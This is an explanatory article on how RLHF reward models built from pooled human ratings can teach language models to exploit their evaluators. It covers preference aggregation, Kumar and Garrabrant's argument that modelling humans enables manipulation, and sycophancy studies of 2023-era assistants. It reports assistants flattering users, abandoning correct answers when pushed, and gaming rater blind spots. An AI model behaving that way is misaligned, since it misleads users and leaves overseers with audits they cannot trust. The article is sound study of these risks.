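# How AI models trained on pooled human ratings learn to exploit their evaluators

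## How ratings from many people become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Nobody tells the language model who the judges are. Some AI safety researchers worry that a system with a model of its human overseers could use it to manipulate them. RLHF raises the narrower question of whether a system can learn to exploit the people who judge it even if nobody ever gave it a model of any particular person.

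A model exploits its evaluators when it wins their approval through what they miss or favour instead of by doing the task better. A short name for this is evaluator gaming, though the term doesn't imply intent. Training that rewards answers whose mistakes go unnoticed will tend to produce more unnoticed mistakes, whether or not anything in the model amounts to a wish to deceive.

Claims of evaluator gaming can mean three different things. A language model may exploit only the model that scores it, getting high scores for answers that no person would like. It may mislead real people into approving a wrong answer. Or it may tailor its answers to one person's beliefs or weaknesses. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Raters are the people whose judgments go into training, while evaluators judge the trained model's outputs, in a study or in ordinary use, and may never have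 been raters.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. The team started with GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, and hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, across a set of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a third set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher-scoring answers. The contractors preferred the outputs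 of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

Researchers call the language model in that last step the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The prompts for this step had no human labels, and the reward model's score stood in for the contractors' judgment. That makes the score a proxy reward, which is the quantity that training raises rather than what the developers want.

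The reward model is usually a language model itself. Developers take a pretrained one, remove its final output layer and attach a layer that returns a single number, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out. To turn comparisons into numbers they rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of responses a and b to the same prompt, then

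P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives each response an even chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair of responses, if a wins a share p of the comparisons, the gap that fits is ln(p / (1 − p)).

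Training the policy then means raising its average reward, with a brake. The standard objective is

average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting anywhere the reward model happens to give high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, interpret β as optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the harder training pushes towards high-reward responses and away from the starting model.

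Best-of-N selection uses the same reward model without training the policy. The system draws N candidate answers from the starting model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N puts more optimization pressure on the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared this method with reinforcement learning, using a "gold" reward model to stand in for true preferences. Reinforcement learning had to drift further from the starting model than best-of-N did, both to improve answers and to reach the stage where the proxy score, given by the reward model being optimized, pulls ahead of the gold score. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score for a given amount of drift but did not measurably raise the gold score, so the penalty is best thought of as a limit on drift that does not make the reward model more accurate.

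Reward models trained on human preferences are now one of several sources of reward. In 2025, *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, described RLHF as the dominant paradigm for aligning large language models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) lists it beside two other sources. One is automatic checks, mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. The other is rubrics, where an AI judge grades a response against written criteria. These sources overlap. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses pairwise preferences to train both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it, and *RRC* (2026) trains its reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 labelled preferences with human-written feedback. The RLHF stage in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, used an existing open reward model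 and collected no new human labels. For image generation, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a Bradley–Terry reward learned from large-scale human preferences with rubrics, partly to guard against exploitation of the reward. These research recipes do not show what mix of rewards the largest laboratories use, but they suggest that pooled preferences are still used alongside other rewards, that they are most useful where no program can check the answer, and that developers sometimes rely on preferences that others collected.

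### One score for everybody

A reward model receives a prompt and a response, but no information about the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but does not reach the model that learns from it. The rater's identity is hidden context because developers combine everyone's comparisons anonymously. The rater's goal is also hidden context if some raters were choosing the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Passing moods and slips are hidden context too.

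The result is a generic rater model, which predicts the judgments of a pool of people without being told who is judging. Gölz and colleagues call the person it represents a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain everyone's comparisons taken together. Ouyang and colleagues said that in their case these tastes were mostly those of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, and they did not claim to represent human values more broadly. In a preliminary check, contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters, so the policy had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. But if the preferences raters share extend to other people, the mistakes they share may as well.

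Pooling ratings corrects for a mistake only if most raters notice it. Suppose a user asks what a loan will cost, and raters compare a correct answer with one that reads more smoothly but adds up the interest wrongly. Raters choose the correct answer if they notice the error and the smoother one if they miss it. If one rater in ten misses the error, the wrong answer wins 10% of the comparisons, and its reward minus the correct answer's is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, so training favours the correct answer. If seven in ten miss it, the difference is ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.85, and training favours the wrong answer.

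Adding more raters of the same kind does not help. The standard error of the estimated gap falls from about 0.22 with 100 independent comparisons to about 0.02 with 10,000, but the estimate still converges on +0.85. Taking a majority vote before training makes the problem worse. If three raters judge each pair and the majority decides the label, the wrong answer wins 78% of the time and the gap rises to +1.29. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers often do reduce disagreement to a single majority label.

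Random carelessness, by contrast, pulls the gap towards zero but cannot push it past zero, because it favours neither answer. If four raters in ten click at random and the other six always spot the error, the wrong answer wins 20% of the comparisons, for a gap of −1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a more general result. If raters' deviations from the average judgment are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then under a mild further condition, and given enough ratings, the learned reward ranks responses by their average value to the raters.

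A shared blind spot breaks that condition. When many raters miss the same error or favour the same superficial feature, their mistakes lean the same way and pooling does not cancel them. In the loan example, the raters' errors favour one of the two answers. The damage can spread beyond that pair because raters see only a sparse sample of comparisons, and the reward model has to generalise from them to new responses, prompts and people. A reward model fitted to many comparisons like the loan example could end up rewarding smooth prose and barely penalising bad arithmetic on prompts that no rater ever saw. A policy trained against it would need no information about any individual to exploit this.

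More data does improve performance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the starting model. Once K exceeds log M, further divergence doesn't help, though collecting more comparisons raises that limit. In these experiments, however, a reward model with 70 billion parameters both supplied the labels and served as the true reward, so the labeller was right by construction. With human raters, more comparisons also bring the proxy closer to the raters' judgments, including their oversights.

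### What pooling does with disagreement

With two responses the winner is simply the one that more raters choose. With more than two, the rule is less obvious, and it is the subject of the central theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues. They proved that Bradley–Terry learning ranks responses by Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that it beats an alternative:

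BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum, over all n responses b, of P(a beats b),

with a response counted as tying with itself. The learned reward of a is higher than that of b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b).

The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between uniformly random pairs of responses, and a reward model that can give each response any number. It also assumes that a rater in a given context always picks the response with the higher value to that rater, and chooses between ties at random with equal probability, but the context can include the noise of ordinary human judgment. Halpern and colleagues give a version in which the candidate responses can come from any distribution, provided the Borda count averages over that same distribution. The idea is much older than language models, and Halpern and colleagues trace its key equation back to Zermelo.

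The proof turns on one fact about the best fit. At the rewards that make the data most probable, no small change to any single reward can improve the fit. For each response, this forces the average win rate that the reward model predicts to equal the average win rate that the raters produced. The predicted win rate rises whenever the response's own reward rises. So a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher reward. (Developers sometimes add a small penalty for large rewards, which changes the numbers and leaves the order alone.)

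Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. Response A is worth 10 points to each of 60% of raters and nothing to the rest. Response B is worth 3 points to each of 90% of raters and 1 point to the others, and response C is worth 2 points to everyone. A has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But its Borda count is 0.57, against 0.60 for B, because 90% of raters prefer B to C. The learned reward therefore ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that Borda-like aggregation can pass over an option that beats every other option in a direct vote. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, inherits the aggregation problem, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*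 (2026).

Borda count matters for evaluator gaming because it rewards broad acceptability. A response does well if most raters find it better than most alternatives, and strong objections from a few lower its score only slightly. This can be a sensible way to settle differences of taste, but it is a poor way to detect an error that only specialists recognise, because a specialist who checked the arithmetic and a rater who skimmed the answer each contribute one comparison of equal weight. A response's score also depends on which other responses it is compared with. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-duplicates of one answer, such as paraphrases, can change the rewards of the others even though nobody's opinion has changed.

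Strength of feeling disappears in the same way. Suppose six of ten raters prefer the first of two responses by 1 unit, and the other four prefer the second by 10 units. If each rater picks the response they like better, the first response wins 60% of comparisons and its learned gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. But the mean difference in value is (6 × 1 − 4 × 10)/10 = −3.4, so training would push towards the response that is worse on balance. The learned gap depends on how the raters choose. If each rater followed a Bradley–Terry rule, the six with a mild preference would often pick the other response by chance. The first response would then win only about 44% of comparisons, and the gap would be −0.25, which has the right sign but is still far from −3.4.

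Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their preference is mild, but they outnumber the users for whom the information matters a great deal, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This happens without anyone making a mistake, because the comparisons don't record how much each person cared. The researchers prove that no learning method can always recover average value from such comparisons, however much data there is.

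Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by a training method's distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average value to users and the average value the method delivers. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, RLHF's distortion grows at least in proportion to how sharply users' choices respond to differences in value. When each user supplies a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about half that much. With the usual limit on drift, the growth for RLHF becomes exponential. These bounds describe the worst case over all possible populations, so they show how large the loss could be but reveal little about how a typical chatbot performs.

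Real reward models can also give bad scores because they don't meet the theorem's assumptions. They cannot score each response independently, since one set of parameters produces every score. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and co-authors for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. In some cases, every rater prefers one response but the fitted reward ranks the other higher, because fitting the rest of the data matters more to the total. A policy that exploits such an error is exploiting the reward model, and people who saw its answer would object, whereas people would approve of the answer in the loan example, at least until they checked the sums. Because reward rises in both cases, experiments on this subject need human judges and an independent record of which answers are correct.

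### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called distributional preference learning. Their reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. One variant predicts a mean and a variance, while the other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of score levels. Both train on the same anonymous comparisons as before. Where the hidden context matters a lot, the predicted spread of scores should be wide and stay wide however much data is added, because it reflects disagreement rather than a shortage of evidence.

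The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one part and the more harmless answer in the other. A reward model trained on both parts isn't told which goal each label reflects. At first this made little difference, because the model could infer the goal from the prompts. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite goal. The hidden context in this experiment was the labelling goal, which the researchers had partly introduced themselves, rather than the identity of human raters.

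Their test used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so for 52.4% of the prompts when trained on helpfulness labels alone, 3.7% when trained on harmlessness labels alone, and 25.1% when trained on the mixture. The distributional models did slightly worse when the team used their average scores, at 30.5% and 32.1%. When the team instead scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range, which marks down answers that raters with different goals would dispute, the rates fell to 20.3% for the mean-and-variance model and 13.4% for the other. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at about 66%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The team scored ready-made pairs of answers and did not train a chatbot against these rewards, so the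 results don't show what a chatbot trained to maximise them would learn to do.

Distributional learning works by detecting disagreement, which limits its use against blind spots that raters share. In the loan example, three of the ten raters caught the error, and a wide spread of scores might have flagged the answer for a closer look. If all ten had missed it, their labels would have agreed, and the model would have had no spread to learn.

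## The proposal to build AI without models of humans

In 2019, three years before InstructGPT, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant asked AI safety researchers to work more on systems that do not model people. Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Kumar was a DeepMind researcher and MIRI associate. Their post, *Thoughts on Human Models*, is about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match people at most intellectual work. Most plans for making such systems safe had them learn what people want from what people say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this carried risks that few researchers were trying to avoid. They did not call their arguments decisive, and they wanted the work they proposed to supplement existing research.

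### Looking good and being good

The post distinguishes people's actual preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, from the procedures for evaluating those preferences. The procedures are proxies, such as whether people approve of an outcome, or how it looks to them with limited time and information. All human models, in the post's sense, are models of these proxies. Kumar and Garrabrant's first concern is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes the target.

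Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a system that designs mass transit for a new city. Its developers are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe. They test it on data from an invented city, then on stranger data, and each time it returns a sensible-looking design with arguments and metrics in its favour. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the developers should now build a real transit network from its designs depends on whether the system models people. If it has information only about transit, a design that looks good to the developers is probably good. If it also has information about what people approve of, the design may be tailored to win the developers' approval, which makes that approval weaker evidence that the design is good.

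The post gives no numbers, but invented ones make the argument easier to check. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and auditors approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. That 20% is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judge correct. The probability that an approved design is good is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. Suppose a second system produces good designs just as often, but its bad designs appeal to auditors, who approve 80% of them. The probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53%, so the city learns almost nothing from the audit beyond the 50% it started with. Even if the second system were the better designer, with 70% of its designs good, approval would raise the probability only from 70% to 72%.

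Kumar and Garrabrant say the developers have lost an independent audit. The auditors use human judgment, which the system's outputs already depend on, so the audit shares information with the outputs it checks. They compare this to an exam, where a student's score reflects knowledge of the material if the student studied it, but reflects skill at exams if the student studied past exams instead. In the second case, the higher the score, the less we can learn from it about anything other than exam skill.

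People prefer not to be wrong about a design, and a system that correctly learned this preference and acted on it would not mislead them. If the system has not learned it correctly, Kumar and Garrabrant expect it to mislead people to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that excluding human models would not remove the problem. When auditors reject a flawed design, the developers debug the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours versions whose flaws the auditors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions, whereas in a system that optimises against a human model it acts within the system's own operation, and far more often. RLHF is an example of the more worrying case, because the reward model's scores steer the policy throughout training.

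### From modelling people to manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant also make a separate argument in the post, about manipulation. Developers may have a sound theory of how to build a safe system and still implement it wrongly, and what the faulty system does will depend partly on what it knows. A good psychological model of people would help it predict the mistakes they will make and the loopholes they will overlook, making it easier to hide its activity, break through security and manipulate its operators. They therefore write that a system with accurate models of people is close in "design space" to one that uses those models to manipulate people.

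One of the proposal's toy examples of a bug, a reversed sign in the objective, soon happened on a small scale. OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2 on human ratings when a coding error flipped the sign of the reward and of the KL penalty. The model kept writing fluent text, but because raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, it quickly learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The training relied on a prediction of what raters in general would dislike, not on a model of any particular rater.

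One reader fairly objected to the talk of closeness in design space, saying that a statistical model that predicts which crimes detectives will solve is not one short step from committing the perfect crime. In a recorded conversation with DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, published in 2021, Garrabrant narrowed the meaning of closeness to whether overseers could look inside a system and tell good behaviour from bad. He said that with 20 years of hard work, researchers might learn to distinguish a superintelligent system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to manipulate them from one that does so for legitimate reasons. He considered this the strongest reason to avoid human models, and said the original post had left it out.

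This version is more precise, but it depends on a forecast of how well researchers will be able to interpret the internals of trained networks. Garrabrant and Shah suspected that much of their disagreement was about that forecast.

### Where a pooled reward model falls

Neither argument requires a model of a particular person. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a highly accurate machine-learning model of human yes/no approval. A reward model trained on pooled ratings differs only slightly, since it predicts which of two answers people will prefer. It counts as a human model by their definition, even though it doesn't represent any one person.

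It also contains a record of where approval departs from quality, which the audit argument depends on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that raters' errors are regular and predictable, so the best predictor of their answers also predicts their errors. In the loan example, the reward model favoured the wrong answer because it predicted the raters' choices accurately. Yudkowsky also claims that a system that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them, but predictable errors alone do not establish this much larger claim.

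Unlike the reward model, the policy can learn to write smoothly and confidently, because such answers scored well, without containing anything that represents a rater. The audit argument still applies to it, because that argument concerns only how far the outputs depend on what people approve of. The manipulation argument seems to require the policy to have some model of the operator, since it would need one to anticipate the operator's next mistake. Language models have plenty of material for building such a model. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained on human-written text and video to be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated virtual world.

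With a generic model of people, a system could exploit errors that many people make, such as trusting a fluent answer or skipping the arithmetic. Exploiting a particular person seems to require knowledge about her, such as that she has debts she has told nobody about, or that she is afraid of illness and will believe a frightening claim about it. Anonymous comparisons from many raters are a poor source of such facts. Neither Kumar and Garrabrant nor their critics distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge, so the distinction here is an inference from how developers pool ratings. It is also blurry, because the reward model and the policy both read the prompt. The rule "people who state an opinion like to hear it confirmed" describes no individual, but a policy that follows it will give different answers to different people once they have stated their opinions.

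An older proposal limits how much detail a system's models of people may have, rather than which people they describe. Arbital, a website of explanations about AI alignment, calls the result a "behaviorist genie", after the behaviourist psychologists who declined to discuss inner mental life. Such an AI would understand technology thoroughly but could model minds only in ways its designers had approved. They might allow it a richer model of the programmers' intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them psychologically. A pooled reward model already somewhat resembles this, since developers train it to predict choices, not to explain them. It can still predict evaluators' common mistakes very accurately. A limit on psychological detail might therefore protect individuals from manipulation but do little to stop AI models from exploiting their evaluators' mistakes.

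### Objections and replies

Shah's main objection was that avoiding human models would sacrifice too much usefulness. He pictured a huge space of behaviours that a system might have, in which each bit of information about what people want halves the number of candidates, so ten bits cut it about a thousandfold. He argued that the most useful systems will be those that get the most bits and interpret them correctly, and that a system with that much information can already model people. Withholding the information would also limit what the system can do. Shah concluded that the research would matter only in unusual circumstances, for example if one group was so far ahead that it could do without the most useful systems.

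Kumar and Garrabrant had granted part of this, agreeing that it was unclear how to specify a useful task without drawing on human preferences, and that modelling people might be the best way to perform well. They also raised the problem of implicit human models. A transit system is for people, so even its specification carries information about them, and an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it. One reader of the post added that measuring an AI's side effects requires deciding which changes in the world count, and that this decision depends on human values. The same reader feared that reducing the total amount of human modelling would leave the remainder in implicit forms that are harder to understand. Someone replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, such as manipulation, not to make AI independent of everything human. That seems right, but it leaves open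 how much implicit modelling is too much.

In the 2021 conversation, Shah argued that how much a system models people depends far more on its task than on the source of its feedback. A system for physics needs to know little about people even if people train it, whereas one for sales needs to know a lot. Garrabrant answered that the training methods under discussion have people oversee the work as well as supply solutions, and that oversight brings much of what is peculiar to humans into the system. Shah agreed that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, but feedback on how a system reached its results will contain a lot of information about the people giving it. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten and add about 1% in a sales system, and admitted that he had made up the factor of ten.

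The concession did not persuade Shah. If oversight inevitably gives a system information about its overseers, then avoiding human models means giving up much of that oversight, which he thought could make AI a good deal safer. Garrabrant replied that the two approaches carry different risks. Without human guidance, developers have to search for ways of reasoning by something like evolution, and may end up with a system they do not understand. With human guidance, they may be unable to tell manipulation from honest work. He did not claim to know which was worse, and wanted research on both because he was satisfied with neither. Shah still thought the oversight approach was over 100 times more likely to work, though he agreed it would be wise to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

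*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, considers whether developers could hide facts about people from a system so that it learns to answer honestly instead of predicting what a human would say. Christiano thought this probably would not work, because training a system to answer questions already gives it enough information to infer how people see the world. He also distrusted any method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. In RLHF, pooling the ratings hides who the raters are, but a model can still learn from the rewards what raters tend to approve.

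### What to expect from pooled ratings

If the audit argument is right, training on pooled ratings should raise approval and quality together where raters can tell good answers from bad. Where they cannot, approval should rise faster than quality, and evaluators should accept a larger share of the wrong answers than before training. The comparison with past exam papers suggests that this gap will widen as optimisation pressure grows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites a related proof by Lang and colleagues that RLHF risks "deceptive inflating" when raters see only part of what happens. The theorem does not show how large this risk is in real chatbots, which has to be measured by experiment.

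One reader of the post suggested testing for the problem by training a system on a distorted version of human approval and checking whether it still avoids what people would condemn without the distortion. The test works only if the researchers know what the distortion hides. New evaluators who resemble the raters cannot supply that knowledge, because they will tend to miss the same errors. A specialist, an answer key or a program that checks the arithmetic would give a more independent audit.

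The distinction between generic and personal models also suggests that a policy shaped only by pooled ratings should mislead different people in much the same way when they ask the same question without personal details. Its answers should start to differ from person to person when the prompt contains clues about who is asking.

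## Sycophancy in human ratings and in the reward models trained on them

A language model is sycophantic when it affirms a user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. This is a form of evaluator gaming. It can look personal even if the model has learned only that people in general like to hear their opinions confirmed.

Researchers had suspected for some time that human ratings encourage sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in the ratings themselves. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they could examine the reward model behind Claude 2 as well as the finished assistants.

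### Four tests of five assistants

The team tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Developers have since replaced all five, so the figures describe assistants from 2023.

In the first test, a user asked for comments on a maths solution, an argument or a poem. Sometimes the user also claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. GPT-4 judged whether the comments were more positive than when the user made no such claim about the same text. The assistants praised texts more when the user claimed to like them and criticised them more when the user claimed to dislike them. One argument gave a broadly correct explanation of why the sun looks white from space. Claude 2 called it a strong scientific argument when the user liked it, but said it rested on a flawed premise when the user disliked it.

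In the second test, the assistant answered a factual or mathematical question, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 admitted a mistake on 98% of questions and changed its answer on 86%. GPT-4 was the most resistant, but still admitted a mistake on 42% and changed its answer on 32%. Changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right.

In the third test, the user added a hesitant guess to the question. A wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. In the fourth test, the researchers chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly, and wrote 300 requests for analysis that named the wrong poet. The assistants often used the wrong name in their analysis without correcting the user.

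### What the raters rewarded

To find out whether ratings encouraged any of this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was better written, and which agreed better with beliefs that the user had stated or implied. Each comparison gave a value φ of +1, −1 or 0. The researchers then fitted a weight α for each feature to predict which response the rater had chosen:

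P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward gap written as a sum of features that people can name. A statistical prior kept each weight near zero unless the data supported a larger one. On pairs not used for fitting, the formula predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time. That is about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same dataset, which was right about 72% of the time.

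Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters chose, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful responses. With everything else equal, no feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Going from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24, compared with 0.85 for the wrong answer in the loan example. The raters therefore preferred agreement only mildly, and a clear difference in quality could outweigh that preference.

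The analysis also counted all agreement alike, even when the user was right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. Their AI grader first assessed the user's claim, then rated the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched human experts' judgments on about 92% of test items. The researchers, most of them at Meta, applied it to about 42,000 examples from three human preference datasets.

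In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries to study differences in values. Much of this preference for agreement was harmless, since the margin was above 14 points for valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, meaning that raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

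Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that human ratings teach models to flatter. They add that if a dataset is full of valid claims, raters could have good reasons to reward agreement, and a model trained on their ratings could still learn a general association between agreement and reward. The generic rule seems likely to form this way, because a reward model can usually detect from the text whether a response agrees with the user but often lacks the knowledge to judge whether the user is right.

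A model infers the user's opinion from the prompt, so more clues about the user can make it agree more. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. But a past conversation with a different invented person also raised it, so some of the effect did not depend on tailoring the answer to the right user.

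### Convincing agreement against the truth

The raters in HH-RLHF chose responses as if they had written the requests themselves, and might have enjoyed hearing their own views confirmed. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested people who had no stake in the views. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave each of being true. For each misconception they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. To make the sycophantic answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

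The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction, with no further details, 95% of the time. A preference for more detailed answers may explain part of that result. The reward model usually scored corrections with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers without internet access then compared each sycophantic answer with the one that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery can hardly explain their mistakes, since they were not the users in the dialogue. They apparently found the false answer more convincing, which makes this a weakness that raters share.

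The experiment was a stress test, because few ordinary answers are chosen as the best of 4,096 attempts at persuasion. The researchers also warn that some of the claims they treated as misconceptions may be true. The experiment still shows that sycophancy can win approval either by pleasing a user or by persuading someone who cannot check the facts.

### What selection and training did

If ratings reward agreement, harder optimisation should produce more sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that it did for some kinds of sycophancy but not others. In one experiment, they drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. With more candidates, the chosen answers deferred less to users' wrong guesses and repeated fewer of their misattributions of poems. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, feedback biased towards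 users' views and repeated misattributions both became more common. In an older model with 52 billion parameters, biased feedback and deference to wrong guesses increased, but repeated misattributions showed no clear trend.

The mixed results make sense if a reward model scores several qualities highly, including agreement and truthfulness. Which of these two increases depends on the prompts, the candidate answers and the method of optimisation. For a clearer comparison, the researchers changed only the text that the reward model read, adding an opening exchange in which the user asked for honesty and the assistant promised it. With this addition, the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers in every test.

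They also instructed a model to be sycophantic about the misconceptions and had the Claude 2 reward model select from 4,096 of its answers. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always favoured the truth. So in roughly half of these cases, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. Shapira and colleagues later found that reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30–40% of the prompts they tested.

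Some of the sycophancy came from earlier stages of training, before models learned from human ratings. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models short biographies of users with political, philosophical or research opinions, then asked the models for their own view. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez's team found that large models trained only to predict text already tended to agree with the user, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models grew with model size and with instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The 8-billion-parameter version repeated the user's opinion 26%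 more often after instruction tuning.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) on three benchmarks, giving nine comparisons. After training on example answers but before preference training, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

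These results count against the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence about reward models, because all three families were trained with direct preference optimisation or a variant of it, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues also note that frontier models wrote much of the example data. Those models had already been through preference training, so human ratings may have shaped the examples indirectly.

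Yao and colleagues suggest that studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every base model (one trained only to predict text) gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave it more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user merely objected to an answer the model had already given, base models mostly kept it, and every later version abandoned correct answers more often. This tendency was present once the models had been trained on examples. Training on preferences then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. So deference to an opinion in the question seems to come from ordinary text, while giving in to an objection seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, only part of which uses ratings.

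### Biases in current reward models

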